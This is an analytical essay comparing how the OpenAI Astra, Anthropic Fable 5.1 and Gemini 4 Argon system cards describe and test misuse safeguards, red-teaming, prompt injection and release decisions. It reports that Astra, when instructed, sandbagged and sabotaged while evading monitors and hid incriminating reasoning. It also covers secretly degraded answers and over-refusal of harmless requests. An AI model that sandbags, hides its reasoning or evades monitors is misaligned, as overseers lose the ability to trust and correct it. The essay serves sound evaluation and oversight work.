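The first obstacle to the virus question is Astra's own training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with high-risk work, using synthetic examples, real conversations and examples it built from its threat scenarios. It kept this training separate from the training of its classifiers so that the layers would be less likely to make the same mistakes. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% of requests get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. Separate training should bring the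 figure closer to 1%, but it can't guarantee independence, because a request may look innocent to both systems for the same reason.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state, and a two-stage monitor, a design it had described in its 2025 cards. A fast topical classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines where the content falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. This saves computing power because most conversations have nothing to do with biology, but the reasoning monitor never examines anything the topical classifier misses.

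If the would-be attacker keeps trying, OpenAI can interrupt conversations and ban the user. It looks for misuse both in real time and after the fact. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter refusal boundary in risky settings. In biology, this boundary makes the model decline a wider range of dual-use questions. In cybersecurity, it rules out most dual-use tasks that the standard policy allows. OpenAI applies the stricter cyber boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, and gives its monitors more context when they check those accounts. Two people could therefore send Astra identical cyber requests and get different answers. OpenAI doesn't give its criteria in the passage that introduces this boundary.

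The extra context addresses a problem that OpenAI describes at length for cyberattacks, in which a user splits an attack into steps that are each permissible and spreads them over several sessions, accounts or products. OpenAI therefore assesses misuse across a whole operation or campaign. It names three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. For biology, it built three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them to selected outside experts, but it does not publish them. It is developing four more scenarios for novel pathogens in case a future model reaches its Critical level. It consulted 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists at a two-day workshop and names the abilities it will watch, including creative ideation, novel design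 and laboratory automation.

One of Astra's safeguards watches for misbehavior by the model itself, whatever the user intends. A monitor follows the model's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and intervenes if it detects severe misalignment, such as the model breaking into a system that nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI runs the monitor whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. For use inside the company, a similar system alerts staff who can stop the work. This design depends on the chain of thought being informative, but OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

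OpenAI also describes some of its internal security. It encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts access to them and isolates development work more strictly than before. It paused internal work that didn't meet these rules until staff brought it into compliance. Few cards describe protections that apply before release. OpenAI did so because Astra's cyber abilities triggered a requirement for safeguards even during internal use.

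OpenAI explains why it has each layer and roughly the order in which they act. It leaves out the details that would help an outsider predict how the layers would handle the virus question. These include the score at which a classifier blocks a reply, the exact policy on laboratory questions, the number of people who review flagged accounts, and how quickly they respond.

### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's system can also hand the request to a different model. Anthropic's cards describe two sets of biological classifiers, which roughly match its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. The older set builds on the classifiers in the ASL-3 report and blocks harmful chemical and biological use, including requests like the virus question, on all of Anthropic's recent frontier models. The newer set restricts frontier research in biology, because Anthropic worries that the model could speed up expert teams working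 on novel weapons. Anthropic combines classifiers with probes, which read the model's internal state.

When one of the newer classifiers flags a request, the result depends on the product. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic explains that its web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the latest Claude Opus model and tell the user which model answered. Developers using the main programming interface get a block by default, with a reason and a category, but can choose automatic fallback instead. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and developers can't turn it off, though the system records each time it happens. This is one of the most specific design claims in any of the cards, because a user can check it by watching what happens.

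Fallback serves legitimate users better than refusal does, because a biologist who triggers a classifier still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. But the protection depends on the fallback model's capabilities and safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the latest Opus model was Opus 4.8, which was far weaker at developing cyberattacks. Opus 5.5 has since caught up with Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests, so if Anthropic still sends flagged cyber requests to the latest Opus model, they no longer go to a weaker model, and the protection would have to come from Opus 5.5's own safeguards.

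In the September card, Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 blocks the same risky cyber exchanges as Fable 5, except that anyone may now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin elsewhere because the model is more capable, and says its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's. The card does not disclose the classifiers' decision threshold.

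Anthropic is less clear about the safeguards on Mythos 5.1. It writes on page 11 of the card that the model relaxes "certain" safeguards for vetted users, but on page 12 that the model "has no safeguards". The second statement probably refers to the configuration Anthropic used in its tests. The difference matters because Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Anthropic offers Claude Security to every Enterprise customer, and those customers need to know whether the model behind it has some safeguards or none.

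Anthropic gives safeguards the most space in cybersecurity, but even there their design takes up only about a page, and tests take up most of the space.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Chapter 2 of Google's Argon report describes the company's safeguards. It covers model training, safeguards that act while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, AI control (measures that limit the damage a misaligned model could do), and trusted access. Training and runtime safeguards each get about a page, while account enforcement shares a page with AI control. This leaves enough room to explain what each layer is for, but not much for policy boundaries or review procedures. The chapter's title refers to both safety and security mitigations, but none of its headings mentions protecting the model's weights.

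Google also wrote about these safeguards for a general audience in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, the day it made the model widely available. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a news article based on that post, lists three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The system analyses the request together with the conversation around it, internal components then look for inputs that only seem harmless, and continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous.

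The analysis of context may matter most for the virus question. A question about a failed laboratory step looks ordinary by itself, but less so if the same user asked earlier how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. The monitoring gives the system another chance to act if the purpose becomes clear only while Argon is answering. The article doesn't explain how suspicious a request must be before a layer acts, or whether a person ever reviews the decision.

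The article also reports that Argon blocks more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects than earlier models did. Without knowing the policy boundary, a reader can't tell whether Google got better at detecting the same dangerous requests or decided to block a wider range of requests. Blocking a wider range would affect many more honest scientists.

Google has published more of the engineering in a research paper than in its public summaries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies how to detect harmful requests to a deployed model by monitoring only its inputs. The probes are small classifiers that take little compute to run. Existing designs did badly when they moved from short inputs to long ones, so the researchers built new designs to handle the change. They got the best accuracy for the compute used by pairing probes with a language model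 that checks requests. Google used the findings in public versions of Gemini.

The paper predates Argon by about nine months, so it can't show which probes Argon uses or how Google set them. But it shows that a developer can explain how a detector works, and even where earlier versions failed, without publishing the exact settings. A system card could include the same level of detail.

Google also controls who faces these restrictions. It first offered Argon to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as free of guardrails. A description of the public product's safeguards therefore doesn't cover every way of using the model.

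### When the description is in another document

Some cards describe a safeguard only by referring to an earlier card. Anthropic states that it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 card has separate sections on cyber mitigations, the coverage of cyber safeguards and their robustness, but its contents list shows none on biological safeguards. Readers have to open the Fable 5 card, from June, to find out how those safeguards handle the virus question.

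The June card has no dedicated section on biological safeguards either. Its main details are in a short section on new safeguards, which describes the classifiers and the fallback arrangement, and in the summary of chemical and biological findings. The summary lists the protections for CB-1 in a phrase each: real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bug bounty with threat intelligence, ways to respond quickly to jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Anthropic refers readers to a blog post for the reasons behind the new biology classifiers and, as in the September card, to a risk report for its estimate of CB-1 risk. It links to the ASL-3 announcement of May 2025 for the security of the weights. Someone who starts with a model released in September 2026 may therefore end up reading about security controls that Anthropic described more than fifteen months earlier,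 for Claude Opus 4.

In the June card, Anthropic says that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such attackers were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. The warning also applies to Fable 5, the public version, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5. Anthropic called its protections against this threat a work in progress and promised to say more in a later risk report.

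OpenAI also relies on an earlier document in the appendix it added to the Astra card on 22 September. The appendix covers two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card. The connection is reasonable, since OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards also build on those of GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, though, OpenAI lists what it changed, including stronger refusal training, the adjustable cyber boundary and the new misalignment monitor. The appendix doesn't identify such changes, so readers can't easily tell whether the older description is still complete.

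Developers have good reasons to refer back to older documents. They often use the same classifiers on several models, and repeating a description in every card would make already long cards longer without adding information. The practice works well if the older document contains the detail, the developer lists any changes, and the older text stays available. The Fable 5 card is a poor source for such references because Anthropic revised it on 11 June and again on 25 June. The first revision replaced the description of a safeguard that Anthropic had changed two days after release.

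### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could help other companies build powerful AI systems without adequate protections. The company's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some to ignore the rule, so it built classifiers to detect work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. In the original card of 9 June, Anthropic disclosed that it would degrade Fable's help with such work without telling the user.

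Unlike the original AI-development safeguard, Anthropic's other new safeguards on Fable 5 let users find out when a biology or cyber classifier had flagged a request. The app named the substitute model, or the API returned a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic changed the AI-development safeguard to match, so that flagged requests would go to an Opus model and the same notification rules would apply.

Hiding a safeguard can slow attackers down. An attacker who is told that a classifier has fired can reword the request and try again, while one who gets a poor answer without explanation may give up or waste time on bad advice. But this reasoning applies at least as strongly to biological weapons, where Anthropic had notified users from the start, so it doesn't seem to explain why AI development needed more secrecy.

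Deliberately weakening answers harms people who trigger the classifier by mistake. Anthropic expected its classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research, but it also said that it had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner, which made some false positives likely. A researcher who got a weakened answer would have had no way to distinguish it from an ordinary model failure, and so no reason to complain. Without such complaints, Anthropic would have lost one of the easiest ways to discover that its classifier was wrong.

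Secretly weakening answers would also have distorted outside tests. Artificial Analysis could count how often Fable 5 switched models because the switches were visible. If Anthropic had secretly weakened some answers instead, Artificial Analysis would have recorded lower scores and probably attributed them to the model's abilities.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the safeguard in the card, since it could have said nothing. But the card is more than 300 pages long, and even a customer who read all of it would not have known which of their own requests the classifier had flagged. Users can learn that a safeguard has affected them only through a notice in the product.

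Anthropic's record of the change is useful but incomplete. The changelog lists the parts of the card that Anthropic altered, including a deleted footnote on how the first version of the safeguard affected the model's alignment, and a section on welfare concerns that Anthropic kept but relabelled as applying only to that version. Anthropic also writes there that the safeguard is "no longer different in nature" from the others, without saying what the difference had been. The revised section on new safeguards describes only the fallback arrangement, so someone who read only that section wouldn't learn that Anthropic had first planned to degrade answers in secret.

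## What the cards say about how well safeguards work

The measured failure rate of a developer's safeguards depends on which part of the system the developer tested. The developer can switch off every filter outside the model and count how often the model itself refuses. It can run one classifier on a set of harmful and harmless exchanges. Or it can test the whole product, in which a request has to get past the model's training, the classifiers and the monitors.

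Results from tests of the model alone, a classifier alone and the whole product aren't interchangeable. Adding layers to the model should only block more requests, so if the model alone refuses 97% of a set of harmful requests, the product should block at least 97% of the same set. It should also block at least as many harmless requests. But the 97% may not hold against real attackers, who choose their own requests and drop the ones that fail. A classifier's score is harder to interpret by itself, because the model might have refused the same exchanges anyway. The argument that safeguards make a capable model safe to release is about the whole product, so tests of the whole product are the most direct evidence for it.

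Most of the misuse figures in the Astra card come from tests of the model alone. The table lists the main ones alongside SecureBio's results for the model with its safeguards on.

| Test | What was running | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts refused, high-risk biology | Model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreak prompts refused, severe biology | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
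| Jailbreak prompts refused, cyber | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Safe responses, severe biology requests | Model alone | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe responses, dual-use biology requests | Model alone | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | Model alone | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| SecureBio: requests it marked for refusal that were refused | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

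### The model alone

OpenAI's main jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models that OpenAI told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. One of these attackers is GPT-Red, the company's automated red-teaming agent. Without the classifiers OpenAI uses in production, Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology (95% interval 95.6% to 98.7%).

This is one of the better-reported safeguard results in the cards. OpenAI explains where the prompts came from, which protections were off, how earlier models did and what the margin of error is. Its description doesn't include the number of prompts, but the margin of error implies about 400 if each prompt is an independent trial. The true margin is probably wider, since prompts from the same attacker are likely to share techniques.

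The comparison with earlier models favours Astra, because the prompts came from attackers who had worked against those models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the same prompts, and OpenAI warns that low scores for older models are expected for this reason. Attackers who had practised on Astra would probably do better against it. The test shows that Astra resists attacks that beat its predecessors, but not how long it would resist someone developing new ones.

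OpenAI checked whether Astra had only learned to recognise the attacks it saw in training. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data. The published figures combine the two halves, but a reader can work out the worst case. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so if all those failures were in the unfamiliar half, it failed on 5.4% of that half. Its resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained against. In cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts overall, so it could have failed on up to 17% of the unfamiliar ones.

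A second test lets the attacker read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns. OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help across a set number of attacks, which is closer to defending against a persistent person. OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of attacks and reports that Astra did better than earlier models, which it considers promising because these attackers were quite different from the ones it used in training.

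The biology refusal scores come from a different set of requests, drawn from synthetic data, red teaming and real use. If the scores are proportions, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests or a margin of error, so a score of 0.998 could mean one failure in 500 or twenty in 10,000. It also reports that Astra scored 0.977 at OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary, but that boundary covers a wider range of dual-use questions, so the score isn't directly comparable with the others.

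GPT-5.6 Sol's results depended heavily on the choice of requests. Without production safeguards, the model gave safe responses to about 94% of severe biology requests in the refusal test but refused only about 10% of the severe biology prompts in the jailbreak test. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains how hard the people or models behind the requests were trying to get past the model's refusals.

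In cybersecurity, OpenAI scores each response from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed) and averages the scores. Astra scored 0.970 on chats from real use, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.992 on synthetic agent tasks, down from 0.998. On a newer set of agent tasks, Astra scored 0.997, up from 0.985. OpenAI built this set from records of real cyber activity and considers it much more realistic than the synthetic tasks. An average of 0.970 could mean that 3% of responses clearly broke the policy or that a larger share were borderline. OpenAI gives no margins of error here, so the two declines may be noise.

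OpenAI writes in the card's overview that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors". The jailbreak tests support that claim, but the scores on ordinary cyber chats don't show a matching improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues along similar lines against OpenAI's claims that Astra is better aligned. It argues that scores on everyday tasks can't support such a broad conclusion, and that if OpenAI means "better on the evals" it should write that. The objection is weaker for jailbreak tests, which resemble the danger more closely, but the more precise wording would help there too.

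### Classifiers and monitors

OpenAI tested its two-stage misuse monitor on examples that biology and cybersecurity experts had checked. These included borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, examples from the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in practice. OpenAI reports that the second stage, the slower reasoning monitor, performs comparably to GPT-5.5, presumably meaning the monitor it used with that model, and gives a table of results for both stages working together.

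The text accompanying the table describes little beyond what OpenAI tested. It doesn't give the number of examples, the share of harmful exchanges the monitor missed or the share of harmless ones it flagged. Readers need both shares because a monitor could catch every harmful exchange by flagging everything. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so even these figures wouldn't show how the monitor performs on normal traffic.

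The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Astra can do more harm when a dangerous request gets through, especially in cybersecurity. If the monitor still misses the same share of dangerous requests, the expected harm goes up. An unchanged monitor could still be good enough if Astra's better refusals offset the added harm, but OpenAI would need to show that the refusals and the monitor miss different requests.

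In the same card, OpenAI reports a more informative test of another monitor, Auto-review, a separate model that checks certain commands before an agent can run them outside its restricted environment. When OpenAI adapted Auto-review for dots, a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, it made 30 synthetic examples of forbidden actions in each of several categories, such as destroying files or spending money without approval, and measured the share that Auto-review rejected. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from its own employees' use and measured how often Auto-review denied them. Thirty examples per category is few, but a reader can compare how often the monitor catches forbidden actions with how often it blocks requests in actual use. OpenAI could report the misuse monitor's results in the same form without disclosing any of the examples.

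OpenAI publishes more failures for its misalignment monitoring. When it told Astra to underperform on the test of dangerous knowledge, it checked whether the first layer of its production monitor detected this. The monitor caught almost none of the deliberate failures across 400 questions, each sampled three times. On 50 coding tasks, it caught less than half, and only 2.1% when OpenAI had also told Astra to avoid detection.

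The monitors did much better when the misconduct was conspicuous. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target outside its assigned task, and a monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning detected every successful attack. In another test, Astra tried to sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor designed for that test, with access to the full record, caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production system was less reliable because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

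Both sets of results are plausible, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks like an ordinary mistake, while an attack on a server leaves obvious traces. A single catch rate for the misalignment monitor would therefore hide a large difference between types of misconduct. The same may be true of the misuse monitor, which has to classify both explicit requests for weapons and laboratory questions that an honest student might ask.

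These tests mostly concern the monitoring OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI describes limits of the version that monitors customers' use of Astra, but doesn't give a catch rate. This monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra actually succeeds in doing so.

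### The deployed system

SecureBio's test of Astra with its safeguards on is the clearest whole-product result for biology. SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of requests it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second. Refusals included full blocks and "soft" refusals, which were replies that a panel of models rated as not answering the question in substance.

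Astra therefore gave a substantive answer to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's own tests of the model alone gave much higher scores, even though the full system should block more. The most likely explanation is that the requests differ and that SecureBio wants models to refuse some questions that OpenAI's policy allows. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it also noted that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in risk, so the 17.1% that got through is not the rate of dangerous answers. To estimate that rate, a reader would need to know what the requests were, how useful the answers would be, and the size of the set, which OpenAI doesn't give.

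Astra answered 17.1% of the requests in SecureBio's refusal set, about half the 33.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol answered, but the share of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked rose from 1% to 4.7%. Astra refused more harmless biology requests than its predecessor in both SecureBio's test and OpenAI's own. OpenAI writes in its overview that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, but that describes its general safety tests.

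OpenAI tested its cybersecurity safeguards on ExploitBench. Astra got full marks without production safeguards. With them on, none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks OpenAI tried produced a qualifying exploit, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it measures whether the attacker gets a working exploit, rather than whether a reply looks harmful. But OpenAI already knew about these attacks and had the chance to prepare for them.

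When OpenAI searched for new techniques, however, it found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added protections against them and says it is still testing those protections. It doesn't state how many jailbreaks it found, how much help they produced or how long each took to find. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and aims to make them slow and expensive to discover. Readers can't tell whether it has achieved that without some estimate of the time and expense involved.

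The nearest figure to a measure of how well the safeguards work is OpenAI's estimate that one part of its automated red teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. A thousand such chips would need a little over eight days to do that much work. The figure covers only the model under test, so the whole effort was larger. In much of the internal testing, the attackers also had access to Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's confidential safeguard policies, which outsiders lack. This effort shows that OpenAI took the search for weaknesses seriously, but not how secure the system is, because the same amount of testing could have found few weaknesses or many.

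Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could. To rate a jailbreak, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden assistance it unlocked and then how much of the model's ability survived. In cybersecurity, OpenAI measured the surviving ability with ExploitBench. None of the organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

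That result deserves some weight, because the testers had experience with OpenAI's models and more information than a normal attacker. But OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they worked, how many attacks they tried or how much help a jailbreak had to unlock to qualify. OpenAI's internal search did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, so "no qualifying jailbreak" doesn't mean that no jailbreak worked. The internal testers had more access, and the jailbreaks they found may not have met the criteria for the outside organisations.

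Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's trusted access programme, lets vetted defenders use Astra with fewer cyber restrictions. With this access, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%. The standard safeguards stop most of this work when a user asks for it openly. But OpenAI designed the test to check whether defenders can do their jobs, and its description doesn't mention attempts to disguise the requests, so the result is weaker evidence of how the safeguards handle a determined attacker.

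Some of the most complete reporting in the card concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack another person's AI agent. The testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts in OpenAI's internal test. The two results can't be converted into each other because the attacks differ. They also measure different things, and the chance of at least one success is what matters to an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI could report misuse jailbreaks the way Gray Swan reported these attacks.

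The tests of dots show that safeguards can still have weaknesses after thousands of attacks fail. OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails, mixed with harmless ones, across 100 runs and recorded no successes. Another attacker, which refined its emails after each failure, made 2,638 attempts and also failed every time. Human testers then found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for approval. OpenAI changed its instructions to the agents and reports that this solved the problems in the scenarios it retested, but says it is still working on known vulnerabilities.

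OpenAI has also used a past failure as evidence. Its tests of difficult hacking problems were linked to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a post before Astra's release, OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This test is useful because it concerns a real incident. But OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong when it ran the test, so the result gives little information about how the safeguards would handle an attack nobody has seen.

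OpenAI had been more confident in its card for GPT-5.6, where it wrote that even if an attacker completed one step on the path to harm, its safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". The later jailbreak results suggest that this claim depends heavily on the classifiers and monitors around the model. In the severe biology set, GPT-5.6 Sol by itself refused only about one in ten of the prompts designed to break models of its generation. The classifiers and monitors might have stopped the rest, but they were switched off for the test.

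### Coverage and robustness at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google test the coverage of their safeguards separately from their robustness. Coverage tests measure whether safeguards respond to the kinds of request they are meant to block, and robustness tests measure whether they keep working when someone tries to get around them. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a classifier might recognise every plain request for an exploit but miss the same request in disguise.

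In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports on both the coverage and the robustness of its cybersecurity safeguards. The coverage section deals with harmful cyber requests, vulnerability finding, and secure and defensive coding, so it includes work that the safeguards ought to allow. The robustness section describes internal and external testing. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and its meaning depends on how Anthropic defines "critical" and how hard the testers looked.

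Anthropic's summary only ranks Fable 5.1 between Fable 5 at launch and Opus 5 for false positives, which shows the direction of change but not how often users will meet a false alarm. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model on 8% of benchmark tasks. That gives a rough sense of scale for the older version, although benchmark tasks aren't typical of everyday use.

The same card contains results for the model without its classifiers. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested it on its own chat website, the site's safety instructions to the model improved the results. A card should report both kinds of test, because results without the instructions make the website look less safe than it is, and a business using the model without them could get worse behaviour than the website results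 suggest.

Anthropic's card has no matching sections for biology, where Fable 5.1 uses the same safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic reports the model's score on virology questions to the nearest percentage point, but the summary gives no comparable figure for the claim that the model will withhold such answers from people who should not have them.

The same safeguards may perform differently on a new model. Anthropic's biological protections include probes of the model's internal state. OpenAI says it trains and tunes similar detectors separately for each model because internal patterns differ between models. Anthropic may have done the same for Fable 5.1. If so, reporting that the new probes performed as well as the old ones would be more useful than reporting that the safeguards are the same.

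Google's Argon report has the most even structure of the three, with parallel sections on cybersecurity and biology for both coverage and robustness. Google explains how it rates the severity of a jailbreak before turning to the two subjects. The coverage tests include radiological and nuclear weapons, while the heading of the robustness section mentions only chemical and biological harm. A reader can still use the contents list to find how Google tested its biological safeguards, which isn't possible in Anthropic's card.

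Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the results of its automated content safety tests only as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The changes were 0.10 percentage points for text, 0.11 for a multilingual test and 0.33 for images. These tests cover Google's general content policies rather than weapons. Without the starting level, a reader can't tell whether the model complies with those policies 99% of the time or 80%. The card adds that the results are consistent with the assessment of Gemini 3.0 Pro, so a reader needs that assessment to learn how safe either model is.

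### Deciding that the safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI often publishes the number it used as a guide when judging a model's capabilities, such as the TroubleshootingBench threshold that Astra exceeded. It gives no corresponding number for judging whether safeguards are good enough. Astra's card doesn't give a refusal rate, a miss rate or a number of successful jailbreaks that would have stopped the model's release.

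According to the card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are "sufficient for Astra's public launch". OpenAI doesn't explain the group's reasoning in the card or say whether any members disagreed.

OpenAI uses the same sentence, with only the names changed, for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treats both models as High in biology, as it does Astra, and judged the safeguards sufficient for all three. On the high-risk biology jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 97.3%, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. Whatever standard OpenAI applied, a model could meet it while failing to refuse about a quarter of these prompts.

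That decision may be reasonable, since Luna is less capable than Astra and the classifiers may catch most of what Luna fails to refuse. But it means that Astra's 97.3% can't have been a minimum requirement, and the figure probably wasn't the reason for the release. The performance of the full system must have mattered more, and OpenAI publishes fewer numbers on that.

OpenAI has a process for fixing weaknesses quickly, and when its own search found new jailbreaks, it added protections and continued. A successful attack seems to lead to a repair rather than a decision about whether to release the model. OpenAI has criteria for a qualifying jailbreak, but it doesn't describe them as a threshold at which a single success by an outside tester would delay the release. Repair is a sensible response to a minor flaw, but OpenAI doesn't say how serious or numerous the flaws would have to be before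 it delayed a release.

OpenAI comes closest to a stopping rule, meaning a result bad enough to change its plans, when it discusses whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning. It found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that the model is aligned. OpenAI doesn't disclose the limit, and it makes no similar commitment in the card for misuse safeguards.

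Google DeepMind separates its estimate of the remaining risk from the decision to accept it. This helps because people can agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether to take it. But the framework's standard is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which a reader can't check against a test score.

Anthropic also expresses its conclusions as levels of risk. In the September card, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change counts in the ratings' favour because it shows that they can get worse. Anthropic still released the model, and the summary doesn't state which rating would have led it not to.

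OpenAI could publish pass marks for its safeguards, as it does with its capability thresholds, which it calls indicative. For example, it could state in advance the lowest refusal rate it would accept on SecureBio's test, the highest acceptable rate of blocked harmless requests, and the number of expert hours its system should withstand. There are good reasons not to rely on a single mark. Safeguards work in layers, so a strong layer may make up for a weak one. Attackers also change their methods, and a developer that trained its model to pass a fixed test could end up with a high score and poor security. The capability thresholds have similar weaknesses, but OpenAI still publishes them. Missing a safeguard mark need not prevent a release, but the company would then have to explain why it went ahead.

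*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of earlier cards from the same three companies, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow a card from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the risk that remains. Astra's cyber section meets most of this standard. OpenAI reports that the model can write exploits, describes the layers meant to prevent misuse, and reports that known jailbreaks didn't produce exploits with those layers in place. But it doesn't explain how much risk remains from jailbreaks nobody has found yet, or why that amount is acceptable.

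OpenAI gives a fuller explanation for dots. It acknowledges that the agents still have known vulnerabilities to prompt injection, but says it considers the release appropriate because attacks usually required a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several applications, and were often hard to reproduce. OpenAI gives no numbers for these reasons, but readers can question each one, and a tester who later found an easy, repeatable attack would know that the basis for the decision had changed.

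## Why safeguard effectiveness is hard to measure

The gap in the cards may be partly due to a lack of good ways to measure safeguards, which would leave developers with less to report even if they wanted to be open. Some capability tests have shared benchmarks and human scores for comparison, but others don't, and safeguard tests have some agreed equivalents.

Capability testers do have some tests in common. Anthropic and OpenAI both used ExploitBench and SecureBio's virology questions, and both can compare their models' virology results with the average score of human experts. But they scored ExploitBench by different rules, and Anthropic reports no human score for it.

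People who test safeguards have shared benchmarks and guidance too. *Fair ASR* (2026), a paper on comparing jailbreaks fairly, lists JailbreakBench and HarmBench among the standard benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer about their safeguards. But developers have not agreed on how hard the attackers in a test should try or what result is good enough. According to *Fair ASR*, many evaluations keep each attack's original settings, so one attack may get far more attempts than another.

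### Proving that a safeguard holds

A single success can show that a model has a dangerous capability. Once Mythos 5.1 has built a working exploit and an automatic check has confirmed it, later failures don't show that it lacks the ability. The effectiveness of a safeguard is harder to measure because the safeguard has to hold against everyone who attacks it, including people who change their methods after each failure. Testers can report that their own attacks failed, but somebody else may find one that works.

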